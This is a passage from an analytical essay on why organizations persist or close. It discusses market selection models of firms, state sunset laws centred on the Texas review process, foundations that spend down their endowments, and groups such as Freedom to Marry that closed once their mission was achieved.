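Imitation may be the most important channel. A founder can copy only organizations she can see, and those are mostly survivors. If she copies them accurately, traits that favor survival will spread even though the survivors have no offspring. But she cannot easily tell which of their traits helped them survive, and in the random-walk example the survivors were only lucky, so they had no such traits to copy.

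A single organization could also meet Arthur's conditions without reproducing. Suppose an agency revises a procedure whenever it leads to a scandal and otherwise leaves it alone. Good procedures then last longer than bad ones, so over the decades the agency builds up a set of procedures that rarely cause trouble, even if nobody planned it.

But cumulative selection inside an organization preserves whatever arrangements people have little reason or power to change, whether or not they help the organization. A pension rule that is slowly bankrupting a firm may last for fifty years because any manager who tried to change it would face a strike. This kind of selection can therefore produce structural inertia as easily as skill at surviving.

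### Do markets select firms that maximize profit?

Business offers the most favorable conditions for selection, because firms that keep losing money eventually have to close. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) proposed analyzing the economy in terms of selection, without assuming that anyone has foresight or aims at the highest profit. He wrote, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability."

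In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that a firm will prosper and expand if its decisions happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximizer, and will tend to lose resources if they don't, whatever actually guides those decisions. On this view, economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, even if no manager had ever tried to.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion. A simple example shows why. A firm starts with 10 units of capital, and each year it has a 55 percent chance of gaining one unit and a 45 percent chance of losing one. If the owners keep all the earnings in the firm, its chance of ever being ruined is (45/55)¹⁰, or about 13 percent. The firm is most vulnerable early on, and its growing capital protects it later.

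Now suppose the owners pay themselves everything above 10 units. The firm never has more than 10, so ten bad years in a row will always bankrupt it. Such a run is certain to come eventually, so the firm is sure to fail even though its business is as good as before.

In Dutta and Radner's model, an owner who maximizes profit seeks the highest expected value of all future payouts, with later payouts counting for less. Each extra unit of capital adds less to earnings than the one before, so beyond a certain level the owner does better to take the money out. The owner values the firm's survival as a means to those payouts. When capital is nearly gone, the owner chooses among risks just as someone who cared only about survival would, but when capital is near that level, the owner picks the course with the highest average earnings, even if it is risky.

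An owner who cares only about profit has an instrumental reason to keep the firm alive, because a failed firm pays no dividends. But that reason justifies only limited spending on survival, and an owner who stays within the limit will eventually lose the firm. The owners whose firms have a chance of lasting forever include those who value survival itself and accumulate more capital than profit alone would justify.

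Dutta and Radner argue that owners who give up some profit for safety can still attract investors, because firms differ in how much they could earn. If investors require a return of 8 percent and a firm can produce 12, its owner can pay them 8 and put the rest toward safety. New profit maximizers may also keep entering the market, but they eventually fail. Suppose nine of them start up every year and last 50 years on average, while one other new firm a year never fails. The number of profit maximizers levels off at about 450, while the number of firms that never fail keeps growing and eventually exceeds it.

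In this example the immortal firms take about 450 years to catch up, which is a reason for caution about the theorem. The firm that paid out everything above 10 units would last about 254 years on average, or about 45 with a ceiling of 5 units. Most real companies disappear long before such calculations matter, usually through takeovers, which the model leaves out. Dutta and Radner concede that the threat of a takeover could restrain owners who accumulate too much. In the study by Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, the managers who kept their lawsuit winnings inside their companies behaved like the model's survivors, but spare cash can also attract a buyer.

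Other models give results closer to Friedman's view. In *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009), firms do not try to maximize anything. One firm enters the market in each period, produces the same randomly set amount in every period after that, and closes if its accumulated profits turn negative. When firms are small compared with the market and entry is cheap enough, newcomers keep pushing prices down until almost the only firms left are those that have the best technology and market conditions and happen to produce the most profitable amount.

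Luo's model and Dutta and Radner's model cover different causes of failure. Luo's firms face relentless competition but no bad luck in an ordinary year, and they never pay out their earnings, so they can fail only through inefficiency. In Dutta and Radner's model, an efficient firm can still fail after a run of losses. Which model fits better depends on the industry. A corner shop with many rivals and steady sales is closer to Luo's model, and an oil exploration company is closer to Dutta and Radner's.

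Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied firms that can affect prices as they grow and shrink. They agree with Friedman that selection favors profit maximizers, but they deny that the economy will therefore behave as standard models of profit maximization predict. In their abstract, they attribute the discrepancy to prices that keep changing as the population of firms changes. A firm suited to today's prices may help create prices that suit another firm better.

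*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) argues that they may not be, because a firm with market power can give up some profit to hurt its rivals even more. Suppose two ferry companies each earn 10 a year, and one cuts its fares so sharply that it earns 7 and its rival earns 3. Both are now more likely to fail, but the rival's risk has risen more, so the company that cut its fares has the better chance of outlasting the other. In a market with thousands of firms, the harm to any one rival would be too small to matter.

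This kind of spite shows that a competitor can outlast the others without being safe. When there are only a few competitors, selection can favor conduct that shortens all of their lives, including the survivor's.

### When selection favors growth

The average size of organizations in a population can rise without any of them growing. Suppose that half have 10 employees and a 4 percent chance each year of ceasing to exist, while the other half have 100 employees and a 2 percent chance. By the Price equation, the average size rises by 0.45 / 0.97, from 55 to about 55.5 employees, in a year when no organization hires anyone. The effect is small, and it stops when only the large organizations are left.

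Selection favors organizations that actively expand only if the benefits of expansion outweigh its risks. Growth can make the firm with 10 units of capital safer or less safe, depending on how it grows. If it builds up its capital to 20 units and carries on with the same business, its chance of ruin drops from 13 percent to under 2 percent. If it doubles the size of its business without adding capital, so that it gains or loses two units at a time, its chance of ruin rises to 37 percent.

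Selection therefore tends more clearly to favor saving than expansion. Dutta and Radner's long-lasting firms accumulate capital, but they don't necessarily add staff, offices or customers. In Luo's model, the survivors are small, since each produces less than the amount that would minimize its average cost. He notes that most firms in most industries also operate below their most efficient size.

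Large size seems to have protected British companies from takeover, but studies of federal agencies found no clear benefit from it, so selection does little to favor large agencies. If agencies still tend to expand, the more likely cause is the officials, legislators and contractors who gain from the expansion.

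## Laws that make an agency expire unless renewed

An agency is usually easy for its beneficiaries to defend because it continues until somebody changes the law. A sunset clause removes this advantage by ending an agency, program or rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters then have to pass a bill to keep the agency, and opponents only have to block that bill.

Suppose a new law needs the consent of two legislative chambers and a governor, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of favoring an agency. Under ordinary law, the agency ends only if all three oppose it, so the chance that it ends is about 3 percent. A sunset clause raises that chance to about 66 percent, because the agency then needs the support of all three to survive. Sunset clauses have ended far fewer agencies than this arithmetic suggests, because real legislators and governors influence one another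 and can demand changes to an agency instead of letting it lapse.

### How the idea spread from Colorado

Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976. According to Colorado Common Cause's *Our Impact*, members of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government, drafted it. By 1982, 36 states had some form of sunset law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Members of Congress have proposed similar laws for the federal government since the 1970s, but Congress has used expiry dates only selectively, as in parts of the Patriot Act.

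Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) reported that a third of the states with sunset laws had extended them to more agencies and programs, and that only North Carolina had formally abandoned its law. South Dakota had suspended its law in 1979. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists five states that had repealed their laws by 2010 and one, Rhode Island, whose program was inactive. Florida repealed its law in 2011.

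In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the economist Ryan Quandt explains why enthusiasm for these laws faded. The first reviews cleared a backlog of agencies that did little good. The remaining agencies then learned how to get through a review, and the process became routine. Some states replaced it with performance audits. Baugus and Bose offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, a state that repealed its law after ten years may already have had most of the benefit.

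### How Texas reviews its agencies

Texas adopted its law in 1977 and still uses it heavily. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the process. The commission, made up of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, reviews a new group of agencies every two years. An agency that the legislature renews typically gets another 12 years. The current schedule covers 134 bodies. A few, including river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, undergo review but cannot be abolished through it.

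Each agency first submits a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then study the agency, take confidential comments from the public, and publish a report. The commission holds a hearing, votes on its recommendations at a second meeting, and sends them to the legislature, which makes the decision. If no renewal bill becomes law, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

The staff first ask whether Texas still needs the agency. They also consider how far it has achieved its mission, whether it duplicates another agency's work, and whether it could protect the public with less burdensome rules. If the agency licenses an occupation, they ask whether market forces or private certification could do the job instead. They also consider whether abolishing the agency would cost Texas federal money, which could save an agency however well or badly it does its work.

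Since 1977 the commission has carried out 603 reviews of agencies and programs. The legislature has abolished 42 of these bodies and merged 54 into others or transferred their work, so about 16 percent of reviews have led to one of these outcomes. With a review every 12 years, that is roughly 1.4 percent a year, well below the 3.8 percent that Lewis found for federal agencies. The comparison is rough, because the Texas figure includes programs and leaves out any agency that the legislature closed without a review, but it gives no sign that expiry dates have made Texas agencies short-lived.

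When legislators close an agency but keep its work, another agency grows. The Texas Lottery Commission, for example, ceased to exist in September 2025 after the legislature passed neither of the two bills that would have renewed it. Reviewers had found that it often played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. Texas kept the lottery and gave it to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. An earlier review had found that this department was already overstretched after decades of taking in new or troubled programs.

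The commission credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and added revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on the commission. The total includes projected savings, most recently a net $135 million over the next five years. Most of that $135 million depends on a staff estimate of what the prison system will save by placing inmates in rehabilitation programs sooner. A Nevada legislative study cited by Baugus and Bose put the return at $27 per dollar for the 27 years to 2009. If the two figures are comparable, the return has fallen, as one would expect if Quandt's explanation is right.

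The current cycle has 16 reviews, mostly of health and social service bodies, and the legislature will act on them in 2027. Langford (2026), in *Texas funeral agency hit for lax oversight of body donations*, reports that reviewers had "serious concerns" about the stability and operation of the Funeral Service Commission. Under a 2025 law, the Texas State Auditor's Office (2026) now also conducts efficiency audits of agencies subject to sunset review, and in October 2026 it published several on agencies due for review in 2029.

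### How agencies and their clients defend themselves

An agency's self-evaluation lets it present its case before the reviewers write anything. Robert Lowry, a political scientist quoted in KERA News' *Several Texas health, social service agencies are under ‘sunset’ review* (2025), says agencies may use it to try to enlist the commission as an ally. In this cycle, the Texas Juvenile Justice Department wrote that providers were scarce and the state's behavioral health services were weak, so its limited resources often went to the young people at highest risk instead of to prevention. Lowry points out that legislators are more likely to notice a problem if the staff report mentions it too. The department used a review of its performance to draw attention to what it lacked. Its officials might have done this to help young offenders or to get a bigger department.

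By 2030, privatized foster care is expected to cost Texas $135 million more a year than it did when the state ran it. The Department of Family and Protective Services attributed the high cost to innovation, according to *DFPS ties high cost of foster care privatization to innovation* (Langford, 2026). That may be true, but almost any agency whose costs have risen could say the same, and legislators would need evidence about how the children fared to judge that explanation.

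Clients can defend an agency as well. Baugus and Bose expect a licensing board's staff, its members and the professionals it licenses to invest in keeping it going. Such support does not always save the agency. Texas once let its dental board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise with another board, as legislators had wanted. The state has a dental board again, and its next review is due in 2033.

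### Fewer agencies, or better ones?

Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews of boards or laws in 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Legislators let 104 (21 percent) of the boards or laws expire. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104 because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states the share was about 11 percent, and four of those states ended none.

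Even some of these terminations were closer to reorganizations. Maryland had too few licensed electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, to justify a separate board. It replaced its State Board of Electrologists with an electrology committee under the state's nursing board.

Reform is more common than abolition. In Baugus and Bose's sample of 15 reviews from several states, legislators renewed seven of the boards or laws with significant changes and five without, abolished two and deferred a decision on one. Baugus and Bose do not claim that the sample is scientific, and they have no matching count from states without sunset laws, which would also have closed some boards and reformed others.

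In his 2009 doctoral thesis at Clemson University, Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than states without them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Sunset laws may limit regulation more than spending. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares how the 50 states review regulations and finds that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation.

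Quandt and Tanner Jones reported a much larger benefit in 2025. Using state data from 1963 to 2022, they estimated that sunset laws raised output per person by about 27 percent within ten years. This is hard to believe, since American output per person normally grows by less than that in a decade. The estimate became meaningfully smaller when they excluded states without a close match for comparison, and Quandt acknowledges that the largest effects come from a subset of states. A state that adopted a sunset law in the late 1970s may also have been about to grow for other reasons, such as a rise in oil prices.

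The evidence suggests that sunset laws remove some minor bodies, mostly in the laws' early years, and afterwards mainly make agencies accept reforms. It does not show that the laws shrink government as a whole.

### Costs, lobbying and hostages

One objection is that reviews cost too much for what they achieve. Reviewing a single board and acting on the results can take several hundred to several thousand hours of work. Texas senator O. H. Harris served twice on the Sunset Advisory Commission, then introduced a bill to abolish it because he thought it had outlived its usefulness. The commission's supporters can point to its savings, which would still far exceed the cost of the reviews even if they were overstated by half. The time that agencies spend preparing for a review is harder to count.

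Renewal dates also give legislators a chance to pretend to doubt an agency's future in order to attract donations from the people who depend on it. Baugus and Bose expected to find that this was the main purpose of sunset laws. They looked for decision-making committees that were more partisan than the legislature and involved its leaders, and found both features in only one of 25 states. They conclude that legislators do sometimes seek donations this way, but that this does not explain why the laws exist. Their test is weak because they did not check whether donations rose before a review. Their better argument is that a licensing board gives legislators favors to trade every year, so a chance that comes about once a decade adds little.

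The most serious danger is that legislators will threaten to let an agency expire, even though nobody wants to close it, to get something else. In 2017 the Texas medical board and several other agencies were about to expire. Dan Patrick, the state's lieutenant governor, held back a bill to extend them so that the governor would have to call a special session on other matters, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. Legislators extended the agencies in that session but did not pass the bathroom bill.

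Defenders of sunset laws reply that legislators need this kind of leverage. The Texas senator Carl Parker said that "with the specter of sunset even the lowliest legislator can have an impact." In most states legislators work part-time, while the governor's appointees run the agencies every day. Legislators could threaten to cut off an agency's money, but the agency is often part of a large department that they cannot credibly defund. Baugus and Bose compare this to the all-or-nothing offer in Niskanen's model. A sunset date makes the threat of refusal credible, and it applies to one agency at a time.

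This reply explains why legislators like sunset laws but does not remove the danger, because Patrick's leverage came from the same source. Texas could reduce the risk by automatically extending an agency for a short period when its renewal bill fails for unrelated reasons. But that would weaken the threat of closure, which Quandt considers essential to any benefit the laws have.

### Agencies created for a temporary task

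A sunset clause usually applies to an agency whose work could continue indefinitely. Some agencies have an end date because their founders expect them to finish their work. Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to deal with failed savings and loan associations and sell their assets. The law gave it until the end of 1996, but Congress later moved the date up by a year, and the corporation closed on December 31, 1995.

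Its task made closing easier. It had a limited stock of failed institutions to deal with, so anyone could see the work running out. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a permanent agency, took over what remained. Many of the staff had come from there and could go back, so their personal stake in keeping the agency open was relatively small.

Congress created the Small Business Administration in 1953 with an expiry date in 1955, extended it, and made it permanent in 1958. Small businesses always want loans, so the agency's supporters never had to admit that its job was done.

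These two cases suggest that an end date works best when the agency's task also comes to an end, but they don't show how often temporary agencies close on time. Carpenter and Lewis excluded agencies meant to be temporary from their study, so their closure rates don't show this either. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that laws that expire should be the norm in certain well-defined areas of policy, even though they can be politically abused.

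### Expiry dates for energy regulations

In April 2025 President Trump ordered ten federal agencies and subagencies to make existing energy regulations expire unless extended. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America’s Energy Regulations* (2025), the regulations would get a one-year expiry date, and any that the agencies did not extend would lapse by September 30, 2026. Agencies could extend a regulation repeatedly, for up to five years at a time, after inviting public comment on its costs and benefits.

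Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) compares the order with the Texas process. In Texas an agency has to persuade legislators to renew it, whereas under the order agencies decide which of their own regulations to extend, although most of these agencies answer to the president.

The agencies also had to amend their regulations to insert the dates, and have done so slowly. In October 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission identified 53 regulations to sunset, according to RTO Insider's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025). The Department of Energy did not issue its rule until May 29, 2026, eight months after the order's deadline.

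The department used a direct final rule, a shortcut that takes effect on a set date unless the agency receives adverse comments. It received such comments and withdrew the rule before its July 13 effective date, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The department had published an ordinary proposal with the same aim on the same day as the direct final rule. It could still attach the expiry dates through that proposal, but only after considering public comments and issuing a new final rule.

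## Foundations that spend everything and organizations that closed by choice

A rich donor can end a foundation much more easily than legislators can end an agency. Legislators who set an expiry date for an agency have to keep refusing requests to extend it. A foundation is funded by its own investments, so it needs no votes, customers or new gifts to continue, and few outsiders can stop its trustees from closing it. A spend-down foundation plans to give away its whole endowment and close. Most foundations have no such plan, partly because of how endowments work.

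### How long an endowment lasts

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, earns 5 percent a year and spends the same amount at the end of every year. If it spends $50 million, its investments replace the money and the endowment lasts indefinitely. If it spends $80 million, the endowment shrinks by $30 million in the first year, earns less in the second, and so shrinks faster. With an endowment E, a return r and annual spending S, the number of years until the money runs out is

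n = −ln(1 − rE/S) / ln(1 + r)

which here gives about 20 years.

The foundation that closes gives away $1.6 billion in those 20 years. The permanent one gives away $1 billion in the same period and still has its original billion, and its total grants pass $1.6 billion after about 32 years. If we discount later grants at the 5 percent the endowment earns, both sets of grants are worth exactly $1 billion today, so the donor is mainly choosing when to give. Giving early is better if a dollar does more good now than that dollar and its investment returns would do later.

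A distant closing date only slightly increases how much a foundation can spend each year. The Leon Levine Foundation has $2 billion from the founder of the Family Dollar stores and plans to close in 50 years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* (2025). If it earned 5 percent a year, it could pay out $100 million a year forever or about $110 million a year for 50 years.

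Inflation makes permanence harder than it looks in the example. If prices rise 2.5 percent a year, $50 million buys half as much after 28 years, and the foundation has to earn about 7.5 percent a year to maintain its purchasing power.

### Why foundations pay out 5 percent

American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5 percent of the average value of their investments each year on charitable purposes. Reasonable administrative costs count toward this, so a foundation meets part of the requirement by paying its own staff. Sato (2026), in *Foundation giving is up—but what about the payout rate?*, concludes that the legal minimum works as a maximum. Of 288 independent foundations surveyed, 142 paid out between 5 and 5.4 percent. The median payout rate has been 5 percent for five years, through a pandemic and high inflation. One respondent admitted that the foundation had "sort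 of backed into" its rate by calculating what the law required.

Other evidence suggests this pattern is less uniform. In the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024), 71 percent of family foundations reported paying out more than 5 percent. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a foundation that pays 5.2 percent counts as above the minimum in one and close to it in the other. Even in Sato's survey, 40 percent of the foundations paid 5.5 percent or more. However, only 8 percent of the foundations she contacted replied, and the more generous ones may have been more likely to reply.

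Trustees who pay out only the minimum usually justify it by saying the foundation should last. The Associated Press reports that they feel obliged to keep it going forever and therefore avoid drawing on the endowment. In Common Dreams' *Philanthropy Must Evolve*, the Marguerite Casey Foundation complains that trustees also cite their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to look after the foundation's interests, as if it were a duty to protect the money. The Marguerite Casey Foundation argues that the duty is to the mission.

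The Casey foundation tried giving more in 2025, when it gave away $130 million, about 15 percent of the roughly $870 million it had at the start of the year. By April 2026 it had about $825 million. Its investment director told the Associated Press that it had made back what it took from the endowment, though it was still about $45 million short. It now plans to give at least $50 million a year. But markets were strong, and a foundation that gave away 15 percent just before a crash would have less left to recover with. The experiment shows that a foundation can give well over 5 percent in a year without ruining its endowment, but not what rate is safe for a century.

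Some trustees have good reasons, based on the mission, to keep a foundation open indefinitely. The Ford Family Foundation in rural Oregon has worked for 20 years with parents who lost their children to the welfare system and later got them back. Its president, Kara Inae Carlisle, told the Chronicle that few other funders there would stay with such work for so long. Whether this argument holds elsewhere depends on the problem and on who else would pay. A trustee who favors permanence whatever the foundation funds is no longer reasoning from the mission. Either the founder asked for permanence, or the trustee has displaced the original goal and now treats preserving the endowment as an end in itself.

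### The Gates Foundation's plan to close in 2045

Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates wrote into their foundation's first charter, in 2000, that it would close several decades after their deaths. In May 2025, in *My new deadline*, Gates moved the closing date up to December 31, 2045, and promised to give away virtually all his wealth through the foundation. He expected it to spend more than $200 billion by then from its endowment and his future gifts, about twice what it had spent in its first 25 years.

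Gates said he was closing the foundation because there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people now. He did not claim that its work would be finished. The foundation's aims are that no mother or child dies of a preventable cause, that the next generation grows up free of deadly infectious diseases, and that hundreds of millions of people escape poverty. Gates wrote that nobody would eradicate polio without money from the United States government, which was cutting its aid. Child deaths then rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, according to his blog post quoted in The Independent's *Gates Foundation unveils $9 billion budget and plans to cut staff*.

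In January, the Gates Foundation (2026) announced a record budget of $9 billion, and its leaders expect to hold spending at that level for five years before raising it, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026). Observer's *Gates Foundation Plans to Boost Giving and Cut Staff* (2026) puts the endowment at about $86 billion in July 2025 and Gates's own fortune at $104 billion. At a 5 percent return, the two together would yield $9.5 billion a year, so the foundation could spend $9 billion a year indefinitely. To reach zero in 2045 after five years at $9 billion, it would have to spend about $18.6 billion a year from 2031. If it spends only $200 billion in total, the later budgets would average just over $10 billion, which would exhaust the money by 2045 only if investment returns were much lower. Gates warned that the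 amount would depend on markets and inflation. Either way, most of the winding down will fall in the 2030s and 2040s.

The board also capped the foundation's operating costs, which cover salaries, travel, buildings and systems, at $1.25 billion a year, or about 14 percent of the budget. These costs were about 13 percent of spending in 2024, and the foundation projected that they would approach 18 percent by the end of the decade without changes. On a $9 billion budget, keeping them at the cap rather than letting them reach 18 percent would leave about $370 million more a year for grants and programs.

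To stay under the cap, the foundation plans to remove up to 500 of its 2,375 posts by 2030. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, called 500 a maximum and said the foundation would review the number every year. Some of the posts are vacant, and some belong to programs that are ending, such as one on early learning. The foundation had roughly 2,100 employees in 2023, according to The NonProfit Times' *Gates Foundation To Sunset, Close in 20 Years*, so the full cut would leave its staff only about a tenth smaller than it was then.

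This case helps separate growth from survival. The foundation had always expected to close and did not need to raise money from the public, but its running costs were still on course to grow faster than its giving, which is consistent with Parkinson's account of administrative growth. Some of the growth may have been worth paying for, since the foundation was expanding its offices in Africa and India. The 18 percent figure is also management's projection, offered to justify the cap. A decision by the board, which includes the donor, stopped the increase.

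Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2020) surveyed organizations that had switched to a limited life and found that nearly eight in ten moved to fewer, larger grants. The Gates Foundation will probably have to do the same to spend more with fewer staff.

### Two foundations that finished

Julius Rosenwald, the head of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up a fund in 1917 that helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South. In 1928 he required the trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He told them that organizations that continue indefinitely almost inevitably become bureaucratic and perfunctory, much as Merton would later argue. Rosenwald died in 1932, and the trustees closed the fund in 1948, nine years before they had to. They did not try to hold on to their positions, though the fund's Sears shares had collapsed after 1929, leaving it with far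 less to give than he had intended.

In 1984 Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, transferred nearly all of it to what became Atlantic Philanthropies. The board decided in 2002 to spend the whole endowment. The foundation made its last grants in 2016, kept a shrinking staff to see them through, and closed in 2020 after giving away about $8 billion. Its last large grants included more than $600 million for fellowship programs that still carry Atlantic's name and continue part of its work at universities and other institutions.

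### Recent decisions, and where the money goes

Some foundations close without first spending all their money on charity. The Evelyn and Walter Haas Jr. Fund in San Francisco will close in 2028, on its 75th anniversary, and divide its remaining assets among three branches of the family. Its chair, the founders' son, wants to help the next generation "shape their own philanthropic paths", according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *San Francisco’s Haas Fund to shutter in 2028, distribute assets to offspring*. The three branches may each give separately, possibly to different causes. If so, the money would outlast the fund's mission, whereas Atlantic's fellowships were meant to continue its work after it closed.

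The Dorot Foundation, which funds Jewish causes and had $158 million in 2025, plans to spend it all and close in 2034. eJewishPhilanthropy's *Dorot Foundation to spend down its endowment, sunset in 2034* reports that the foundation's leaders cited threats to democracy in Israel and the United States. They announced the closure before settling the details so that grant recipients would have time to plan. In September 2026 the Wallace Global Fund (2026) announced that it would spend its entire endowment and challenged other foundations to pay out more.

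The Stupski Foundation decided in 2019 to close in 2029. In 2025, in response to federal cuts, its leaders raised that year's spending from about 25 percent of the remaining assets to 76 percent. Its chief executive, Glen Galaich, told the Chronicle that moving the money was "the only thing a foundation really needs to do." He sees the organization purely as a means of doing that, with no further use once the money is gone.

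Donors who spend all of a foundation's money often use it to set up something that will outlast the foundation. The Levine foundation is considering grants that would give other nonprofits their own endowments. Exponent Philanthropy's *Should Your Foundation Exist Forever?* lists other options, including a scholarship fund at a university or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which the donor's family can keep recommending grants. A researcher who counted only closed foundations would overstate how much of this money was no longer meant to last.

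### How many foundations plan to close

In the National Center for Family Philanthropy's latest survey, with data from 2024, 13 percent of family foundations had decided to operate for a limited time, up from 9 percent in both earlier rounds, in 2015 and 2020. Another 28 percent had decided to last forever, 26 percent revisited the question periodically, and 32 percent had not decided. Exponent Philanthropy's 2025 survey, mostly of foundations with few or no staff, found that 9 percent planned to close, in 13 years on average, and 76 percent planned to be permanent. The share planning to be permanent probably differs so much because the family survey offered "we revisit this question" as an answer. Without that option, many foundations that have never discussed the matter will describe themselves as permanent.

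Limited-life foundations are more common when measured by assets. *Foundations' Sunsetting* (Gopal, 2014) cites an analysis in which foundations planning to close held 24 percent of the assets of the 50 largest American foundations in 2010, up from 5 percent in 1960. The Gates Foundation must account for much of that.

According to the Chronicle, donors choose to limit a foundation's life mainly because they want to make an immediate impact, fear that later generations will ignore their wishes, or have family circumstances that make it sensible. A donor who closes a foundation so that others cannot redirect it puts the foundation's goal ahead of its survival, as Bostrom expected agents to do.

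### Abolitionists, marriage campaigners and a charity that failed

An organization that lives on gifts and volunteers has no endowment to spend down, and its members can disagree about whether it has achieved its purpose. The American Anti-Slavery Society had this dispute in May 1865, after Congress had passed the Thirteenth Amendment abolishing slavery and while the states were ratifying it. William Lloyd Garrison, who had helped found the society in 1833, moved to dissolve it, arguing that its purpose was accomplished. Wendell Phillips and Frederick Douglass opposed him. Douglass argued that slavery was not abolished until Black men had the vote. Garrison lost by 118 votes to 48 and resigned as president, and Phillips succeeded him.

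Both sides could cite the society's constitution. Its stated object was the complete abolition of slavery, but it also committed members to removing prejudice so that Black Americans could share civil and religious rights equally with whites. Phillips's side had the stronger case, because within months several Southern states passed laws that forced many freed people back into labor they could not leave. The members then kept to the goal they had set and dissolved the society in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. Southern states later found ways around that amendment too. If the members had waited for equality in practice, they would have had no reason to close in their lifetimes.

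It is harder to dispute that Freedom to Marry met its goal. The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded it in 2003 to win same-sex marriage throughout the United States, and ran it as a campaign rather than a permanent institution. The Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. The group spent the following months recording what it had learned and helping its staff move to other jobs, then closed in early 2016. Larger gay rights organizations remained to defend the victory.

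That December, the Empire State Pride Agenda, a New York gay rights group, announced that it would also close, saying it had completed its main agenda. This decision drew more criticism, because New York then protected transgender people only by regulation. The state legislature did not pass a law protecting them until 2019.

Organizations also close by choice when their programs work less well than expected. Ben Williamson and Sarah Eustis-Guthrie founded the Maternal Health Initiative in 2022 to train health workers in Ghana to advise new mothers on contraception. They shut it down in 2024 after concluding, from their own pilots and other research, that the program would prevent far fewer unwanted pregnancies than they had hoped, partly because many of the women were unlikely to conceive in the first months after a birth. The idea was plausible enough that they could have kept raising money.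 Closing in this situation serves the mission, but it requires founders who are willing to measure their results and publish them.

Closures by choice are hard to count. In *Tales from the Grave* (1996), Mark Hager and colleagues asked people from nonprofits that had closed in Minneapolis and St. Paul why their organizations had ended. Some said their mission was complete, while others cited small size, lost funding or the departure of key people. Some of these answers may be wrong, because someone whose charity ran out of money may prefer to remember that its work was done.

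### What made closing possible

In several of these cases, a living donor or founder wanted the organization to close. Gates, Feeney, Wolfson and the founders of the Maternal Health Initiative all had the authority to close theirs, and their reputations did not depend on its continuing. But a living founder is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rosenwald's trustees closed his fund 16 years after he died, the founders' children are closing Haas and Dorot, and Garrison wanted to close his organization but was outvoted. Authority seems to matter more than being the founder. Garrison needed a majority of the members, while a foundation's board can decide among a few people.

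An early date helps people plan. An older study described in InvestmentNews' *Small family foundations grapple with losses, costs* found that most foundations intending to spend down had not yet started, and that those with a set time frame were more likely to have prepared. The date also changes whom the organization hires and what it promises grantees. Until the money is gone, trustees can usually move the date. Gates has already moved his once, to an earlier year, and he will be 90 when the foundation is due to close. If the endowment were nearly empty by 2044, the board would find it difficult to extend the foundation's life, so heavy early spending is a stronger commitment than announcing a date.

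A measurable goal mattered most to the organizations without endowments. Members could check whether an amendment had passed or a court had ruled, and the Maternal Health Initiative could act on the result of its pilot. The foundations mostly had open-ended goals and used a closing date instead. Either a measurable goal or a closing date gives people an agreed point at which to stop.

Staff are less likely to resist a closure if they can find other work. Freedom to Marry's employees had skills that other campaigns wanted, and Gates Foundation staff have two decades' notice. The leaders of the Haas Fund acknowledged that closing would hurt employees and grant recipients, and promised to handle it with care. Foundations also employ few people relative to the money they control, so they can afford to help their staff generously.

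These conditions are weaker evidence than they look because they come from organizations that closed or promised to. The March of Dimes had a measurable goal and years of warning, and O'Connor had the authority to close it, but he chose to continue. To learn how much each condition matters, researchers would have to compare organizations that closed with similar ones that did not, and the data for that barely exist. The Johnson Center, a research center on philanthropy, says firm figures on foundations that are closing are elusive.

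The best-known cases are those whose leaders wanted others to copy them. Feeney publicized his example for that reason, and Galaich has spent much of his remaining time at Stupski urging other foundations to close. A foundation that dropped its plan to close would be much less likely to publicize the decision. Several of the examples are also still only plans. Haas plans to close by 2028, Dorot by 2034 and Gates by 2045, and the Levine foundation's trustees have about half a century to change their minds.

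## Whose interest an organization's survival serves

Freedom to Marry's leaders may have been willing to close because the mission was complete, or because their staff could find other jobs and nobody had much to lose. Many voluntary closures have the same two possible explanations. To learn why other organizations resist closing, we need cases where the mission and the members' interests conflict.

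### Predictions that differ

Two facts matter when an organization might close: whether anyone else could do its work as well, and how much its members would lose.

| | Members would lose a lot | Members would lose little |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else could do the work as well | Both motives predict resistance | Only mission reasoning predicts resistance |
| The work is finished, or others could do it as well | Only member interest predicts resistance | Neither predicts resistance |

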